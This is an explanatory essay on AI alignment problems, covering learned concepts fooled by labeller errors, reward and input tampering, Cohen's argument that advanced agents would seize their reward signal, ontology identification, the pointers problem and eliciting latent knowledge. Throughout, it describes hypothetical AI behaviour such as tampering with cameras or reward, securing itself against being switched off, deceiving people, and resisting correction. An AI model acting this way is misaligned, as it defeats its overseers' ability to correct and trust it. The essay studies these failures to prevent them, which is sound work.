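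A worked example shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose User2 gives 1,000 positive labels, and ten of them go to plastic fakes that fooled her. A standard way to compare hypotheses charges each one for its own length in bits, plus log₂(1/p) bits whenever it gave probability p to a label that occurred. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident mistake costs a lot. The hypothesis "User2 labels strawberries, with a 1% error rate" gave 99% to each of the 990 correct labels and 1% to each of the ten mistaken ones:

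990 × log₂(1/0.99) + 10 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 14.4 + 66.4 ≈ 81 bits

A hypothesis that specifies exactly what gets the button pressed predicts all 1,000 labels, so encoding them takes no extra bits. It therefore scores better than the strawberry hypothesis if stating it takes fewer than 81 additional bits, or about ten characters of ordinary text. Adding a list of exceptions to the strawberry hypothesis doesn't remove its disadvantage, because identifying which ten of the 1,000 labels were wrong takes about 78 bits alone.

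Whether 81 bits is enough depends on what the learner can already model. A weak learner would need far more than 81 bits to build a model of human perception from scratch, so it would learn about strawberries and treat the fakes as noise. A capable system may already model User2 in detail because it has to predict what she does. It then needs only to attach the label to a different part of that model, which could take few bits. The method can therefore pass every test on the weaker system and still fail on the capable one.

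More data of the same quality makes things worse. With 10,000 labels and 100 fakes, the strawberry hypothesis needs 808 bits to account for the mislabelled examples. Better labelling helps. With one fake per thousand, the hypothesis needs about 11 bits per thousand labels, and with no mistakes the button hypothesis loses its advantage. User2 sincerely believed that each of the ten fakes was a strawberry, so "User2 thinks it's a strawberry" predicts the labels as well as "the button gets pressed" does, until she presses the button by accident. The calculation assumes a learner that trades off accuracy against length in this way. Nobody has measured how many bits a neural network needs for either concept, so the calculation shows how the wrong concept could win, but not that it usually does.

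Arbital considers several remedies, including a *conservative* learner, which plans outcomes as similar as possible to those with positive labels. If User1 always bought strawberries at one supermarket, the learner would buy the same brand there. This rules out the robot on tiny legs, but it also rules out most new ways of doing a task, which are often what people want from a capable system. It doesn't rule out plastic fakes, because ten of the positive cases in the worked example were fakes.

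The AI could also notice the ambiguity and ask whether its users meant strawberries or things that look like strawberries to them. It would have to describe the difference, because experiments would give the wrong answer. If it made a convincing fake, User2 would press the button, and if it pressed the button itself, the label would also be positive. A User3 added to overrule User2's mistakes could be fooled too. Asking therefore works only if the AI thinks of the right question early enough and doesn't interfere with the channel its users answer through.

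A third approach forbids the learned concept from using the AI's model of User2 or of the button. But then the best permitted concept may be a very complicated property of the object on the pedestal that amounts to a description of what fools User2. Arbital suggests this might be avoidable, for example with a learning algorithm that caps the complexity of "strawberry" once it has learned the concept well enough. It proposes testing such ideas in a toy environment where the simulated labeller makes regular mistakes and the AI can reach the button.

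### Two kinds of tampering

*Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal diagrams to work out when an agent gains by interfering with its reward. Arrows in these diagrams run from the agent's choices to the things they affect, and from those things to the reward. If the agent's choices affect part of the reward machinery, and that part affects the reward, interfering with it could be a way to get more reward. The paper distinguishes two forms of tampering. Suppose a program in the household robot awards a point whenever the camera shows a cup in Maria's hand. In *reward function tampering*, the robot rewrites the program to award points for anything. In *input tampering*, it leaves the program alone and shows the camera a picture of a cup in Maria's hand.

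To stop an agent tampering with its reward function, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) recommends *current-RF optimization*, in which the agent judges every plan by its present reward function. A robot considering whether to rewrite its program can foresee that Maria won't get a cup if it does. Its present program rates that as a bad outcome, so the robot gains nothing from the rewrite. Preventing input tampering requires something more like Hibbard's proposal, in which the reward depends on the state of the world in the agent's model instead of on camera readings.

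In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Michael Cohen calls reward function tampering a phantom problem for agents that plan with a model, because an agent that already knows its reward function doesn't need to model it as something its actions could change. He thinks input tampering is real, but that the solution works only in a known environment, where designers can give the agent a correct model. Nobody can write such a model of the real world. This seems right about the general case, although the diagrams are still useful for showing which influence a designer has to remove. They don't show how to find the variable that should replace the camera's report.

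*Reward hacking from a causal perspective* suggests giving feedback on an agent's internal reasoning as well as its behaviour, so that a person who sees a plan to deceive can lower the reward. This could help a good deal if people can find such a plan in the network and recognise it as deceptive.

### The argument that advanced agents would seize their reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) develop this worry furthest in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They consider an agent that learns about its goal from what it observes, and conclude that "it can never disambiguate the message from the referent". When people send a reward because something in the world pleased them, the agent may infer that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no later observation can refute that inference.

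Cohen explains the reasoning in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The box is assumed to be accurate, which sets aside every difficulty about human values. A camera films the number, and the agent receives the number the camera sees as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. On the *distal* model, reward equals the number on the box. On the *proximal* model, it equals the number the camera sees. Both models fit the past perfectly, so the agent tests them by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model, and from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

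This argument requires fewer assumptions than the strawberry case, where the wrong concept gained its advantage from User2's mistakes. The magic box never makes a mistake, and the agent creates the deciding case itself.

The conclusion depends on six assumptions, and Cohen names possible exceptions to most of them.

| Assumption | A case where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | A narrow task that a fixed routine can do well |
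| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | A deliberately pessimistic agent, which Cohen has designed |
| It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model | A chess program, for which "winning earns reward" is far simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
| Testing the two models is cheap | An agent that plans only a short way ahead |
| An achievement is probably possible for an agent with enough options, unless some theoretical argument could rule it out | An agent and its operator sealed in a room together |
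| An advanced agent beats a weaker one in any game it can win | A world in which nobody ever builds agents that capable |

An example with invented numbers shows why the planning horizon matters. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.8 per step honestly, would earn 1 per step by controlling the camera, and loses one step's reward by running the experiment. Over 1,000 steps, success would gain it 0.2 × 999, or about 200, so the experiment is worth losing 0.8 even if the agent gives the proximal model only a 0.5% chance of being right. Over five steps, success would gain it only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the experiment is not worth running if the agent has any doubt about that model.

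The last two assumptions make a broken reward signal catastrophic. In an article republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans, so it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. One of the podcast's hosts asked why it wouldn't do something easier and hack its own memory. Cohen replied that people would notice and switch it off, so it would need to secure its position either way.

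The same host's colleague suggested showing the agent some covered cameras during training and telling it that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that somebody has to tell it through a signal, such as a button. A revised proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees unless the button is pressed, then fits just as well. But it is somewhat more complicated, and Cohen was interested in whether repeating the trick could make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to adopt. In the strawberry calculation, this would make the wrong concept more complex instead of improving the labels.

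Other critics deny that a trained agent would aim at reward. They point out that people don't generally try to maximise the dopamine in their brains. In his essay, Cohen answers that humans are a poor guide to agents that learn from reward alone, because humans have innate drives as well as learned ones. He also describes an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to work out where the reward in each game comes from and then pursue it.

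That example establishes less than he claims. It shows that a capable agent has to use reward as evidence about how to succeed, but not that the agent would count a number on a piece of paper as success. Human players study a game's scoring closely, and many of them have no interest in points from a cheat code. An agent with that attitude could understand the proximal model completely and still leave the camera alone. Whether training produces such agents is an empirical question, and the evidence now includes measured cases of tampering. But the critics' view isn't very reassuring on its own, because an agent that doesn't aim at reward must aim at something else, and nobody has shown that it would be what the designers meant.

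Cohen and his co-authors also discuss ways to build agents that break one of the argument's assumptions, such as making them plan over short horizons, imitate people or avoid risk. These changes make agents less useful, so developers may not want them. An agent that has stopped learning is another exception, because no experiment can change which model it believes. The version of ChatGPT that Cohen discussed in the interview was partly like this, since users couldn't send it rewards, which appeared only in the developers' training data. Cohen expects developers to want agents that keep learning from their work, and the argument applies much more directly to those agents.

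## Goals written in terms of a world model that later changes

Even if designers attach a goal to the right states of a learned model, as Hibbard's proposal requires, the agent may later replace that model with one built from different things as it keeps learning. For example, a goal defined by the number of atoms of some kind can't be evaluated in a model without atoms. *Ontology identification* is the problem of keeping a goal tied to the same external facts through such changes.

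### The diamond maximiser

The standard test case is the diamond maximiser, which is meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, chose this goal because physics seems to define diamond exactly. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The score for a possible history of the universe is the time each carbon atom spends bonded this way, added up over all carbon atoms.

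The definition doesn't have to match ordinary usage everywhere. In the gas neopentane, one carbon atom in five is bonded to four other carbon atoms, so a fifth of its carbon would count as diamond. This does no harm, because almost all the carbon in a large diamond counts, so a maximiser would make diamond. Yudkowsky asks only that whatever scores highest be something people would recognise as diamond. Even that is easy to get wrong. A commenter quoted his definition as requiring three carbon neighbours and asked whether it should be four, as it now is. Carbon atoms with three carbon neighbours form graphite, the material in pencils.

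In Yudkowsky's simplest version of the agent, it has unlimited computing power, its hardware is sealed off from the world, and there are no other agents like it. He thinks the main remaining difficulty is then probably ontology identification. As with Maria's cup, this difficulty doesn't come from the complexity of human values.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two obstacles. The designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since protons consist of quarks and quarks may consist of something else, and they may not know how the agent represents diamonds. *Ontology identification*, a technical tutorial on LessWrong, calls these an unknown territory and an unknown map. In its example, a programmer shows an AI some graphite, some carbon nanotubes and a diamond, and notes which parts of the AI's model respond. The AI then revises its model to run more efficiently,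 and the programmer no longer knows which parts of the model represent carbon.

The unknown map is the more pressing obstacle in practice. According to Arbital, an AI will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics. But the best-known thought experiment uses the unknown territory because it is easier to state exactly.

### An agent that can conceive only of atoms

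Nobody can give AIXI a goal about diamonds, because its designers can read only the predicted sensor data in its hypotheses. In one of Arbital's examples, a successful hypothesis is a program that simulates a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and predicts AIXI's inputs. To count diamonds, a utility function would have to find that civilisation inside the program, decode its thoughts and look for a concept resembling diamond.

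AIXI-atomic is a variant whose hypotheses people can read. Its imagined designers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and they build it as follows:

1. Every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms, with up to 10¹⁰⁰ particles spread over up to 10⁵⁰ light-years.
2. All hypotheses use the same format, in which a carbon atom is an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to.
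3. A fixed rule converts simulated light falling on the agent's webcam into predicted webcam data.
4. The agent adjusts the probabilities of its hypotheses as observations come in.
5. The utility function counts type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected count.

Classical physics has known faults, such as the prediction that a hot object gives off unlimited ultraviolet energy. The designers patch their simulated physics until it reproduces everything they have observed so far.

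Suppose the webcam now shows a screen that flashes as radium decays. A physicist could conclude that atoms have nuclei, but none of AIXI-atomic's hypotheses contains a nucleus. Its simplest remaining explanation is probably that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, is simulating a quantum universe and feeding the results to the webcam.

The utility function still runs without error, but it counts the type-6 objects in the outer universe, where the giant computer is. On this hypothesis, the diamonds in our world are only patterns in the computer's memory, so the function doesn't count them. The agent therefore tries to maximise the amount of diamond in the outer universe. Arbital doesn't predict what the agent would do in our world.

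Letting the agent believe in quantum universes would not be enough to fix this. Suppose it gives them a total probability of p, but the utility function finds no type-6 objects in them and returns a constant c. The expected utility of an action a is then

p × c + (1 − p) × E(diamond | a, a universe of classical atoms)

The first term is the same for every action, so the agent's choice depends entirely on the second, however small 1 − p becomes. If p is 0.999999, the agent is almost certain that it lives in a quantum universe, but it would still pass up a chance to turn the Moon into diamond for the slightest gain in the one-in-a-million case. An agent that doesn't care about our universe therefore behaves the same way as one that can't believe in it.

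Designers today know about quantum mechanics and wouldn't make this mistake. But Arbital points out that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and physicists may yet find something more fundamental.

### What counts as carbon

Common sense suggests that when the agent learns about nuclei, it should decide that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons, and count those. Arbital calls the problem of producing this behaviour *utility rebinding* and says that nobody has a candidate formula for it.

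Even a working formula would have to make choices that the old goal left open. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight neutrons. It forms the same chemical bonds, weighs more and slowly decays into nitrogen. The agent can discover all of this by experiment, but not whether a carbon-14 atom counts as carbon before it decays. Yudkowsky's definition counts carbon-14 as carbon because it allows any number of neutrons. AIXI-atomic's designers couldn't have specified this, because they didn't know about neutrons.

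Hardly anyone cares how a diamond machine treats carbon-14, but Arbital gives a parallel case about whether chimpanzees count as people. Someone who has met only people and objects such as rocks can apply the word "person" without hesitation. Then they learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of those parts, including means-end reasoning and empathy, but not others, such as recursive language. If they redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities, they have to choose whether to include chimpanzees, and that choice determines how much chimpanzees matter. They would still have to make it even if they knew every relevant fact about chimpanzee brains.

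An AI could leave such decisions to its programmers, but its goal must then include a definition of "programmer", which may fail in the same way. If the AI defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms and now finds only quantum fields, it won't be able to identify whom to ask. The tutorial describes this problem as especially serious because a mistake here could disable the mechanism for correcting other mistakes.

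Arbital suggests separating out the part of the problem that involves no choice of values, such as how an agent should redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only kind. A solution would at least keep the goal referring to the right things in clear cases while people decide about the rest.

### De Blanc's translation procedure

Peter de Blanc (2011) had already attempted a formula for very small models when Arbital claimed that nobody had a candidate. His paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that replaces its old model with a better one. AIXI-atomic never replaces its model, so it never has to translate its goal. De Blanc's agent might have learned classical physics and been given the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If its new quantum model doesn't refer to atoms, the agent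 can't evaluate its goal until something translates it.

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Both models have the same available actions and possible sensor readings.

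To translate the goal, he looks for a map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it maps to. He also wants a map from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not exactly reverse φ. The maps may depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are nearly identical, the maps should match their states almost perfectly.

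Good maps allow each model to simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, for instance, one can translate the current state into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the result back. De Blanc measures the error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D(P‖Q), which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes drawn from P using a code designed for Q. It is zero if the distributions match and infinite if Q rules out something that happens under P. He adds up the divergences of the matrices' columns and chooses the maps that minimise

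Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The sums compare predictions about movement, and the other two terms compare predictions about sensor readings. (The published formula has an extra matrix in each of those two terms. The matrix sizes rule this out, and de Blanc's own explanation describes the terms as written here.)

His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to walk past an end. Its sensor tells it whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

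De Blanc ran a hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the total error. It found several local optima, and the map below is the best result from ten runs. The last column shows what the map would do to an invented goal of standing at the second location from the left.

| New location | Old location it maps to | Utility for "right end" | Utility for "second location" |
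|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should therefore stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc mentions one other somewhat plausible answer, that the agent should stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than it thought.

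No maps between the two models could remove every error, since the old model's four locations can't reproduce a walk along the new model's five. For example, when the agent moves right from new location 2 to new location 3, the old model represents this as a move from location 2 to location 3. The reverse map then places the agent at new location 3 with a probability of only 28.3%, and at new location 4 with a probability of 71.5%. This error adds log₂(1/0.283), or about 1.8 bits, to the total.

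The original goal survives because the sensor can detect the place the goal refers to. If new location 5 mapped entirely to an old location in the middle, the old model would assign zero probability to the reading the agent gets there, and the divergence would be infinite. A goal may not survive if it depends on a difference the sensor can't detect. Suppose the new model has one state for a real diamond sealed in a box and another for a perfect fake. If the agent is equally likely to end up in either state, and both give the same readings and respond alike to every action, then a map that swaps them has exactly the same total error. The procedure could then attach the goal to the fake, just as the shuffled reading in the three-object world attached "Cup" to the spoon.

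De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and hopes others will improve on it. It works only for finite-state models and takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if their states are continuous. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their understanding of the world changes, since an agent meant to serve human values might need to do the same.

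Translating a goal almost correctly into a new world model could be worse than failing completely. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) reproduces a ranking of the dangers by Stuart Armstrong. He rates the danger as low if the goal becomes so scrambled that the agent can't affect it, and highest if the goal survives with a lot of noise added, because people would have difficulty noticing the change.

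### Ways to find diamond again

Other proposals try to make the goal easier to find in whatever model the agent adopts. One is to restrict the agent to hypotheses in a language that people can read but that can still account for any pattern in its observations. Arbital's example is a dynamic Bayesian network, which represents the world as variables that influence one another over time. The designers could search such a network for the cause of a picture of a diamond, which they can't do in an arbitrary program. They would hope that the simplest accurate network already contained a category for diamond, even if it was far down a long list. But the best network might simulate some other program, and then the designers couldn't read the part that matters, as with AIXI-atomic's giant computer.

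If the model is readable, a program could search it for something that fits a description of carbon. It would look for an object made of three kinds of smaller object, six of each, and bonded to four objects like itself in a tetrahedral pattern. The designers could repeat the search after every revision of the model, without knowing in advance where carbon would be represented. But they would need a good guess about how the model represents atoms, and their description might include or exclude cases they hadn't considered. The description above requires six neutrons, so it excludes carbon-14, which has eight.

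The designers could instead identify diamonds as the cause of pictures labelled "diamond". As with the strawberry on the pedestal, this does not single out the stone, because the light, the geological pressure that formed the stone and the laws of physics also help cause the picture. *Ontology identification* suggests that several well-chosen sets of labelled pictures might together single out the stone, but it leaves open which sets would do this for an agent that searches hard for anything that fits. Arbital also describes a worry that it credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If an AI can model distant superintelligences, one of them could simulate many copies of the AI and so control what the AI considers the most probable cause of its observations.

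The proposal closest to how people think uses maps with several levels. An aircraft designer thinks about wings but knows that they are made of atoms. An agent with such a map could have a goal about diamond as a hard, sparkly material, and the goal would still apply whatever that material turned out to be made of. According to the tutorial, a theory of such maps would very likely suggest how to rebind goals when no question of value is involved. But both entries say that nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with such maps, even with unlimited computing power.

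If a system's representation of the world changes slowly, or in ways its programmers can follow, they can reconnect the goal to the new representation by hand after each change, as a stopgap. Arbital therefore counts this problem among those that developers are more likely to avoid in practice.

### One problem or several

In a master's thesis in philosophy at the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification, which all these proposals treat as a single problem, is several problems of very different difficulty. He divides them by whether the level of detail or the context changes.

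| Kind of change | An example from the thesis | What the agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | Heat turns out to be the motion of molecules | A law that links the old category to the new one |
| Multiple realisability | Different patterns of brain activity can all be pain | More observations, and sometimes an understanding of the theory |
| Incommensurability | "Mass" means something different in Newton's physics and in Einstein's | An understanding of the theories behind both concepts |
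| Environmental context | An agent that drives people to work learns how large the universe is | A test of whether the wider setting matters to the original intent |
| Social context | "Human being" comes to include people with computer chips in their brains | Evidence from how people speak and behave |

Pärnpuu illustrates environmental context by altering de Blanc's corridor. The agent is in the second row of a grid and can move only left or right. The top row then turns out to be one square longer than the others, so the square furthest to the right is in a row the agent can't enter. It's no longer clear what "the right end" refers to, even though no category has split into smaller parts. Pärnpuu suggests using simulation to check whether such a change makes the original goal easier or harder to achieve.

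He treats two other problems as related special cases. A goal may rest on a false belief, as when someone builds a machine to fight disease by killing witches. Or the stated goal may never have captured what its designers meant, as when a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces.

The division is useful because it separates changes that more facts can resolve from changes that require people to decide something. The categories are harder to separate than the table suggests. Even the diamond maximiser, which seems to belong in the easiest category, involves a decision. "A carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons" is the sort of linking law Pärnpuu has in mind, but adopting it also means deciding that carbon-14 counts as carbon. An agent would also need to identify the kind of change before choosing a remedy, and Pärnpuu offers only a partial test for this. He accepts that most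 real cases mix several kinds, and he is inclined to think that one theory will eventually cover them all, partly because the human brain already copes with so many of them.

### Christiano's objection

In comments under Arbital's entry, Paul Christiano questioned whether there was a separate problem here. AIXI-atomic goes wrong because its designers wrote down a model of the world and defined diamond within it. Christiano thought everyone already agreed that this approach would not work for real systems, and that it was almost as obvious that it would not work for diamonds. An AI that learned from its observations what a "programmer" is could use the same method to find programmers under a new theory of physics. More likely, its beliefs about what the word refers to would change along with its other beliefs and help it arrive at the new theory.

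The example of a jeweller makes this plausible. She learns the word "diamond" from stones, and if she later studies nuclear physics, she still picks out the same stones. Her concept wasn't defined in terms of type-6 objects, so it still refers to something after nuclei are discovered.

Six months later, after several discussions, Christiano wrote that he still considered the objection serious. He reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently reacted the same way. When he pressed people at MIRI, they fell back on a subtler justification, which he had not seen anyone set out in public. He granted that getting agents to care about things in the real world seems to be a real problem, but he found ontology identification "a very strange way of describing or attacking the problem".

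This seems right as a criticism of AIXI-atomic, and it removes much of the worry about undiscovered physics. It helps less with unfamiliar cases. A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a later LessWrong post, describes two situations that have the same labelled examples, but where the right answer to a new case is yes in one and no in the other. A learner that must never wrongly say yes has to answer no in both, so it can't get every case right from limited examples. A diamond maximiser that accepted only carbon-12 would lose little from this caution, because about 99% of natural carbon is carbon-12, but a medical robot that refused to recognise anyone unlike the patients in its training data would do serious harm.

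A concept that updates correctly still has no effect unless the agent's behaviour depends on it. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nate Soares of MIRI, who writes as So8res, discusses a proposal to train an agent around diamonds, shape its rewards and hope that it comes to care somewhat about diamonds. He expects that even if it did, it would probably fill the universe with something other than diamond. This is his judgement, not an experimental result. A related post, *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all*, argues that such training proposals misread the diamond problem, which asks how to build a mind that cleanly pursues a particular objective. Soares's prediction concerns a difficulty that Christiano had already acknowledged, so the two disagree less about what is unsolved than about whether an idealised diamond maximiser is a good way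 to study it.

Christiano later returned to the problem of the unknown map. According to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a central problem in alignment is getting a trained model to reveal what it knows when its cameras show something false, such as a diamond still in a vault after a thief has taken it. The model learns its own concepts, as Christiano's objection recommended, but its designers still have to find out which of those concepts correspond to their own.

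## Goals that depend on variables in a human's own model

Designers write a diamond maximiser's goal in terms of its own world model, which causes problems when that model changes. When an AI system works for a person, the goal is first defined in the person's world model. For example, Maria's mother wants Maria to be happy, and her world model has a variable for Maria's happiness, but the model of a robot that helps her may not. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth states this problem mathematically. He represents the person as an idealised agent with consistent preferences, so the argument doesn't depend on human irrationality.

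### A person as an idealised agent

Wentworth's agent has a causal model, which is a set of variables X with arrows running from causes to effects. A few of the variables are observations, such as the light that reaches her eyes. Most are latent, such as whether her daughter is happy. Her utility function u(X) gives a number to every combination of values, and she takes the action a that maximises

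E[u(X) | do(A = a)]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen according to her model, and "do" means that she brings the action about instead of just observing it. (Seeing people carry umbrellas is evidence of rain, but picking up an umbrella doesn't make rain any likelier.)

She can do this without calculating u. Suppose u adds up the happiness of eight billion people, and she is choosing between two birthday presents for Maria. Only Maria's term differs between the two, so she can ignore the rest of the sum. This is how Wentworth accounts for people caring about strangers they have never thought about. It also lets u depend on variables that nobody, including her, has estimated.

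Expected utility is only her estimate of u. If her brother went missing ten years ago, she may hope that he has had a good life but may never find out whether he has. A convincing forged letter would raise her estimate without giving her what she wants.

A robot built to help her has to predict what its actions will do, and it can use her model or its own. If it uses her model, u is well defined but the predictions may be wrong. Suppose she believes that fevers come from bad air, and in her model incense has an 80% chance of preventing one and a mosquito net has a 10% chance. If the true figures are 0% and 70%, a robot that plans with her model will burn incense instead of hanging the net.

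With its own model, the robot predicts better, but u may be undefined. The robot's model consists of other variables, Y, and u accepts only values of X. The robot needs a translation f that turns each state of its model into a state of hers. It could then maximise

E[u(f(Y)) | do(A = a)]

with the average taken over its own predictions. For fever, f might be a test of whether Maria's temperature is above 38°C. But if her mother wanted Maria's four humours to be in balance, as medieval doctors did, there may be no f to find. Finding f, where one exists, is the pointers problem.

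Better engineering of the robot's model doesn't remove the dilemma. The fault may lie in the person's model, which designers don't get to choose.

### What rankings and choices leave out

The obvious way to learn f and u, from what the person says and does, can teach an AI the wrong goal. In Wentworth's opening case, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little news coverage. She would hate this world if she knew, but the pictures don't show the killing, so she ranks it as highly as a peaceful one. She gives low rankings to worlds where mass graves appear in the news. The AI may therefore learn that she wants mass graves kept out of the news, and steer towards worlds where killings go unreported. Her estimate of u from the pictures is high in these worlds, although u itself is very low.

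She could instead rank the AI's possible actions by what she expects each to cause, so that a misleading picture no longer earns a high score. For this to work, she has to be able to think through the consequences, her model has to predict them correctly, and the actions have to have a place in her model. A medieval villager, for example, couldn't sensibly rank two programmes of genetic engineering. Testing her model's predictions against what she sees helps only partly, because u depends mostly on things she doesn't see.

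Watching her choices has a different limit. Suppose her utility is u = m + w × s, where m is Maria's happiness, s is the happiness of a stranger she will never meet, and w is how much she cares about the stranger. If two presents leave s unchanged, the difference in utility between them is m₁ − m₂. This doesn't depend on w, so her choice between the presents can't show how much she cares about the stranger.

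A mother's choices don't even show that she cares about latent variables. In a comment under his post, Wentworth points out that one can average the utility function u over the latent variables to get one that depends only on observations and actions. An agent with the new function behaves the same as an agent with the old one. Suppose Maria is happy 90% of the time when she smiles at a present and 20% of the time when she doesn't. A mother who gives happiness a utility of 1 then chooses the same presents as one who gives a smile 0.9 and no smile 0.2. A robot that learned the second function could use a drug to freeze Maria's face into a grin and score 0.9. Her mother would be horrified, but her past choices don't rule out the second function because she has never had to choose between a present and such a drug.

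All this applies to a perfectly rational person. Armstrong showed that if people may be irrational, even a preference for simple explanations of their behavior won't settle what they want. For example, someone who eats a lot of ice cream might like it and choose well, or hate it and always choose badly. Both explanations fit the behavior, and they are about equally simple.

In Wentworth's ghost example, a person values the happiness of ghosts, but there are no ghosts. Her variable corresponds to nothing, so it isn't clear what an AI should do for her. One commenter saw no crisis here, since a person can want any ghosts that exist to be happy without believing that there are any. Demski's version is harder to dismiss. In it, almost everyone justifies honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by saying that these things please the ghosts of their ancestors. People who then learn that there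 are no ghosts might not trust their own first reaction.

A critic of this version replied that most of a person's motives don't involve ghosts, so the wish to protect one's family would survive. That is probably true of most people, but Demski's concern extends well beyond ghosts. An accurate physical model may also have no variable for happiness or tables, yet people still want tables after learning that tables are made of atoms.

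### Letting people revise their own concepts

One response is to find the best available translation between the two models and use it. Demski objects that this imposes a solution from outside, even though the person may have views about how to translate her own concepts.

Demski uses depression as an example. Many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single hidden cause. Suppose people can't follow the details and think of depression as one thing, while an AI models every link between the symptoms and has no variable for depression. If its designers tell it to make people believe they are cured, it may deceive those people. If they make it use the cruder human model, its treatments will be worse than they could be. A good translation between the two models would help, but one may not exist. In that case, Demski would rather the system recognised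 the problem than used the least bad one available.

Demski's alternative relies on the fact that people can trust someone else's judgement of a hidden variable over their own. He imagines a psychiatrist who won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Most people would accept her view of how depressed they are. Demski proposes that an AI should pursue people's values using models that, by people's own standards, track the things they care about. People need to believe that the AI's estimates follow the truth. If designers instead rewarded the AI for agreeing with people's estimates, it could do well by fooling those people.

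The same reasoning applies to beliefs. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, it will make plans that Maria's mother doesn't trust, even if it has her exact utility function. Demski therefore wants the AI to learn her *prior*, the starting point from which she weighs evidence, as well as u. He thinks this loses nothing, because if the AI's own model deserves her trust, an AI reasoning from her prior would come to trust that model too. Readers of an earlier post of his objected to this because human beliefs are often badly wrong. He answers that the AI should learn the prior that people endorse on reflection, and how they think one should revise a concept when the thing it stood for turns out not to exist.

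Wentworth agreed that the best possible solution would need something like this. He still thought a general method for matching models probably exists, provided it can report an error in cases like ghosts.

Demski's proposal sensibly answers the question of who should decide about the ghosts, but it needs a pointer of its own. What people would endorse on reflection is another latent variable in a human's model, and no sensor measures it. Demski includes this difficulty in his list of variations as *compressed pointers*, which are goals such as "help Maria's mother get what she wants". Such a goal can be much simpler than a full description of what she wants, but it also gives an AI a reason to make her want things that are easier to provide.

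An AI could avoid this by always serving what she wants at that moment, so that it gains nothing from changing her later. But its goals would then change whenever hers did. If designers instead fix the goal to what she wants when they switch the AI on, it may resist her when she changes her mind and tries to correct it.

### The diamond in the vault

Research on *eliciting latent knowledge* looks for f in trained networks. In *ARC's first technical report* (2021), the Alignment Research Center calls learning this mapping the core difficulty. The report itself, by Christiano and colleagues, imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault with a great many sensors and moving parts, too complicated for people to operate. The AI works as follows:

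1. A *predictor* takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge how good such predicted videos look, and a second model learns to make the same judgements.
3. A search program tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video scores best.

Some action sequences score well because they swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. Extra cameras would help, but the search program would then look for plans that defeat those too. Christiano and colleagues want to use information that the predictor already has. If the predictor correctly predicts that a tampered camera will show a diamond after a theft, its internal state must somehow reflect the tampering.

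"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes adding a *reporter*, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People can only supply training answers when they are sure what happened, for example when a weak AI has operated the vault and any tampering was obvious. The hope is that the reporter will still answer honestly in cases that people can't check.

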